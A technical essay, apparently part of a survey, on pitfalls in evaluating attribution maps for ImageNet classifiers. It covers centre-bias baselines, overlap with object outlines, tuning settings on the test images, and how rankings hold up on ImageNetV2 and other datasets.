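Such scenes cause a problem even when researchers explain the predicted class. Suppose a photograph shows an ant and a ladybird, and the classifier gives "ant" a probability of 0.5, "ladybird" 0.4 and everything else 0.1. If removing the ladybird reduces the probability of "ladybird" to almost zero without changing the other logits, the probability of "ant" rises to about 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83. A faithful map for the probability of "ant" should therefore give the ladybird a negative score, while a faithful map for the logit should give it zero. Many attribution methods explain the logit, but the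 usual deletion test tracks the probability, so it can penalise a map that is faithful to the logit. Tracking the logit, as Murphy and Shrestha do, avoids this mismatch.

### Large objects in the centre

People tend to put the object in the middle of the frame when they take a photograph, so a map can look good even if it was made without the classifier. A common localization test draws a box around the high-scoring part of a map and compares it with the box a person drew. The map passes if the overlap between the boxes is at least half of the total area they cover.

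A fixed rectangle in the middle of the image that covers half of its area passes for any object whose box covers at least a quarter of the image, as long as either the box or the rectangle lies inside the other. If the object's box lies inside the rectangle and covers a share a of the image, the overlap is a / 0.5, which reaches the passing threshold of 0.5 when a is 0.25. If the object's box surrounds the rectangle, the overlap is 0.5 / a, which is never below 0.5.

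*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) reports that such a rectangle located objects in the validation set better than two published methods did.

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) studied systems that learn to locate objects from class labels alone. A longer version of the study, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), includes a soft round blob in the centre of the image as a control. On ImageNet, the blob scored 48.9 out of 100, averaged over three overlap requirements (lenient, medium and strict). CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, scored 62.4, which closed only about a quarter of the gap between the blob and a perfect score.

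Other datasets also have central objects. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, the blob scored 55.9 and CAM 70.8. On 100 classes from OpenImages, a more varied collection, they scored 46.7 and 60.5. These two datasets have exact object outlines, so they are scored with a different measure from ImageNet, but the blob was 13 to 15 points behind CAM on all three.

The usual preprocessing of ImageNet photographs strengthens the effect. Murphy and Shrestha, for example, resize each photograph to 256 pixels and keep the central 224 by 224. For a square photograph, this removes 23% of the area, all near the edges.

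These results concern localization, but the blob could also do well on deletion. If a classifier relies on an object in the middle of the image, removing the middle first removes its evidence, so a good deletion score would be correct. But the blob would mark the same region if the classifier relied on a corner. A method's good average score therefore doesn't show that its maps reflect what the classifier relies on unless it clearly beats the blob's score. This control is especially relevant to methods such as Ra-NEM and AHA, whose networks could learn during training that the centre is usually a good guess.

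Adding the blob to a comparison is easy, because the same map can be used for every photograph. Researchers could also use the official boxes to pick out photographs with an off-centre object, where a real method should beat the blob by more. Nourelahi and colleagues partly addressed this by excluding photographs in which the object's box covers more than half of the image, since such an object is easy to locate with almost any map.

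### Overlap with the object as a standard

Boxes and outlines are attractive as a standard because they look like a correct answer. ImageNet-S provides exact outlines of ImageNet objects, which exclude the background that a rectangular box includes. Murphy and Shrestha use these outlines to calculate the share of a map's positive attribution that falls on the object. They use the same formula as the grid pointing game, with the outline in place of the target cell.

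They keep this result separate from faithfulness, and their ResNet50 figures show why. The last column is the insertion score minus the deletion score when they rank only the pixels that count for the class.

| Method | Share of positive attribution on the object | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.567 | 0.020 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.518 | 0.076 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.505 | 0.086 |
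| Plain gradients | 0.488 | 0.004 |

SmoothGrad has the best overlap of these four methods but comes third on the removal test. Plain gradients put nearly half of their positive attribution on the object, although their removal score is close to zero. Part of this overlap comes from the size of the objects, because a map with the same positive score everywhere would have an overlap equal to the fraction of the image the object covers. SmoothGrad also leads on the removal test when the sign is ignored, so the two columns don't always conflict.

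Choe and colleagues explain why a perfect account of the evidence may not match the object's outline. They divide an image into patches and score each patch by the probability that an image containing it belongs to the class. For the class "duck", suppose that a head scores 0.9, water 0.4 and feet 0.2, because most ducks in the photographs are swimming with their feet out of sight. A threshold low enough to include the feet would also include the water. A threshold can separate the whole object from the background only if every part of the object scores higher than every part of the background.

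When the goal is to locate ducks, this is a problem with the training data, and Choe and colleagues suggest adding photographs of ducks with visible feet and of water without ducks. But the outline is the wrong standard for explaining a classifier that uses the water, just as the box around the car is when the classifier relied on the road.

The object's outline can also be a poor guide when classes often appear together. Beyer and colleagues found a monitor in 87% of the "desktop computer" images and a keyboard in 78%. A classifier that picked one of the correct labels at random would be about 30% accurate on this class, but two of the best networks in 2020 reached 71%. They had evidently learned something about which object the label would name. Beyer and colleagues didn't examine where in the image that information was, but it need not be inside the computer's outline.

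The new boxes give a rough measure of how much ImageNet classifiers depend on context. Volkov and colleagues cropped each photograph to its largest annotated object and ran eight models on the crops.

| Model | Full image | Largest object only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 80.6% | −10.8 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 90.5% | 79.5% | −11.0 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.3% | 79.6% | −8.7 |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 78.5% | −9.3 |
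| SigLIP2 | 88.5% | 81.5% | −7.1 |
| Gemma 4 | 75.4% | 69.8% | −5.6 |

The first four were trained or adapted to predict ImageNet labels, while SigLIP2 and Gemma 4 also learned from text. The object alone was enough for most photographs, but the drop for the first four was around 10 points. The missing background explains only part of this drop, because cropping also enlarges the object, and Volkov and colleagues suggest that networks trained on full photographs perform poorly on tight crops. The crops can also understate reliance on context, because a network may use the background in a full photograph even if it doesn't need to.

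Overlap with an outline therefore becomes a test of faithfulness only when researchers have separate evidence that the classifier relies on the object.

Nourelahi and colleagues compared two box-based scores with insertion and deletion and found correlations between −0.10 and 0.18. This adds only weak evidence that overlap and faithfulness are different things, because they pooled maps from networks with very different confidence levels. Confidence strongly affects insertion and deletion but has much less effect on where a map's highest scores fall, so even two good measures of the same quality could have a low correlation.

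### Using the same photographs to tune and to test

Almost every attribution method has settings, such as the number of masks or the amount of noise. *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* points out that these settings are hard to choose when there is no known correct map. Researchers can choose the settings that score best on the validation set, but if they report results on the same images, the score will be slightly too high.

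Choosing the best of several settings can inflate the winner's score by chance. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and the part of each setting's score that is independent of the others has a standard deviation of 0.1 across photographs. With 1,000 photographs, the standard error of each average is 0.1 / √1,000, or 0.0032. The highest of the ten averages is expected to be 1.54 standard errors too high, or about 0.005. That is more than the gap of 0.003 between the top two methods in Murphy and Shrestha's ResNet50 comparison with the sign ignored, but far too little to explain a lead of 0.1. With 100 photographs, the expected inflation would be about 0.015.

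By 2019, newer object localization methods had raised the reported accuracy on ImageNet from 43.6% for CAM to 48.7%. Choe and colleagues found that researchers had often chosen settings by looking at results on the test images. In their own comparison, Choe and colleagues gave every method the same separate tuning set and used the best threshold for turning each method's maps into boxes. The longer version of their study reports the following averages over three networks, with each newer method shown as a difference from CAM.

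| Method | Change to the classifier's training | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | none | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 |
| Hide-and-seek | hides random patches | +0.2 | −1.9 | −2.4 |
| CutMix | pastes in patches from other photographs | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| SPG | adds guidance from its own foreground masks | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| ADL | hides or emphasises the highest-scoring regions | −0.7 | −1.2 | −3.3 |
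| ACoL | adds a branch that learns from the remaining regions | −1.2 | −5.5 | −4.2 |

Methods published after CAM no longer appeared to improve on it. Tuning on the test images was one cause of the earlier apparent progress, and another was that earlier papers had used a fixed threshold that suited some methods better than others. The case is still a warning for research on faithfulness, where new methods also keep outperforming older ones on familiar photographs.

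Some validation images may have been used to train the classifier. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes research that found duplicate images in the training and validation sets, despite the organisers' efforts to remove them.

### A fresh sample

ImageNetV2 is a set of 10,000 newer photographs that researchers collected by imitating ImageNet's original procedure. It has the same 1,000 classes, so existing classifiers can run on it without retraining. If an attribution method scores best only because it suits the particular photographs in the original validation set, its lead should shrink on ImageNetV2.

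*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* makes this kind of comparison for localization. It ranks 30 settings of each of the six methods in the table above, once on ImageNetV2 and once on the validation set. Kendall's tau between the two rankings ranged from 0.87 to 1.00 across all combinations of method and network. Even at 0.87, about 93% of the pairs of settings were in the same order in both rankings.

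This is encouraging, but the task was easier than ranking good attribution methods. Some settings used learning rates so low that the network hardly changed, or so high that training failed. These would rank near the bottom on any set of photographs. The experiment also measured overlap with boxes, so it doesn't show that a faithfulness ranking would be equally stable.

ImageNetV2 images were also selected somewhat differently from the original validation images. Beyer and colleagues mention that classifiers lost about 12% in accuracy on ImageNetV2, although improvements on the old set carried over to the new one. They cite later work that traced the drop to an unintended bias in how the new images were selected. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) found more than one valid label on about 48% of ImageNetV2 images, compared with 16% of the original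 set, though different relabelling procedures may account for part of this gap. If attribution methods rank differently on ImageNetV2, the cause could therefore be busier scenes rather than overfitting.

If the ranking stayed the same, that would rule out overfitting to individual photographs, but not a bias towards the kind of photograph that ImageNet contains. A method that benefits from central objects would probably also benefit on ImageNetV2, whose images were collected by a process similar to ImageNet's.

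### Other datasets and what ImageNet still offers

Testing on a different kind of photograph is a better check for that bias, and the localization results show that it can change the ranking of methods. Hide-and-seek is first on ImageNet but fifth of six on CUB. The Spearman correlation between the rankings is 0.32 for ImageNet and CUB, 0.64 for ImageNet and OpenImages, and 0.83 for CUB and OpenImages. With only six methods, these correlations are very uncertain, and the top five methods on ImageNet are within one point of each other.

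The gaps are clearer for single networks. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) reports that on ResNet50, hide-and-seek scored 75.9 on CUB compared with 70.4 for CAM, but 63.8 on ImageNet compared with 64.1 for CAM. A method's advantage on birds can evidently disappear on ImageNet's wider range of objects.

The Meta-Rank study found that faithfulness rankings often vary between datasets too, although SmoothGrad came first on all three datasets in the adversarial test. None of these studies isolates the effect of the photographs, because a dataset with new classes also requires a newly trained classifier.

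ImageNet still has an advantage because its ready-made classifiers let researchers change one thing at a time and rerun old comparisons on the same networks and photographs. Even so, published scores are hard to compare because the settings differ so much between papers. The images are varied, but unevenly, because so many of the classes are dog breeds.

The validation set is also large enough to be used to study its own flaws. Using the annotations that Volkov and colleagues published, researchers could rank the same methods separately on the 28,685 photographs with one correctly labelled class and on the 15,279 that also show other classes. If the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.15 across photographs, the standard errors of the average difference would be about 0.0009 and 0.0012, respectively. A change of 0.005 in a method's lead between the two groups would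 be clearly visible, with the classifier, the fill and the score held fixed.
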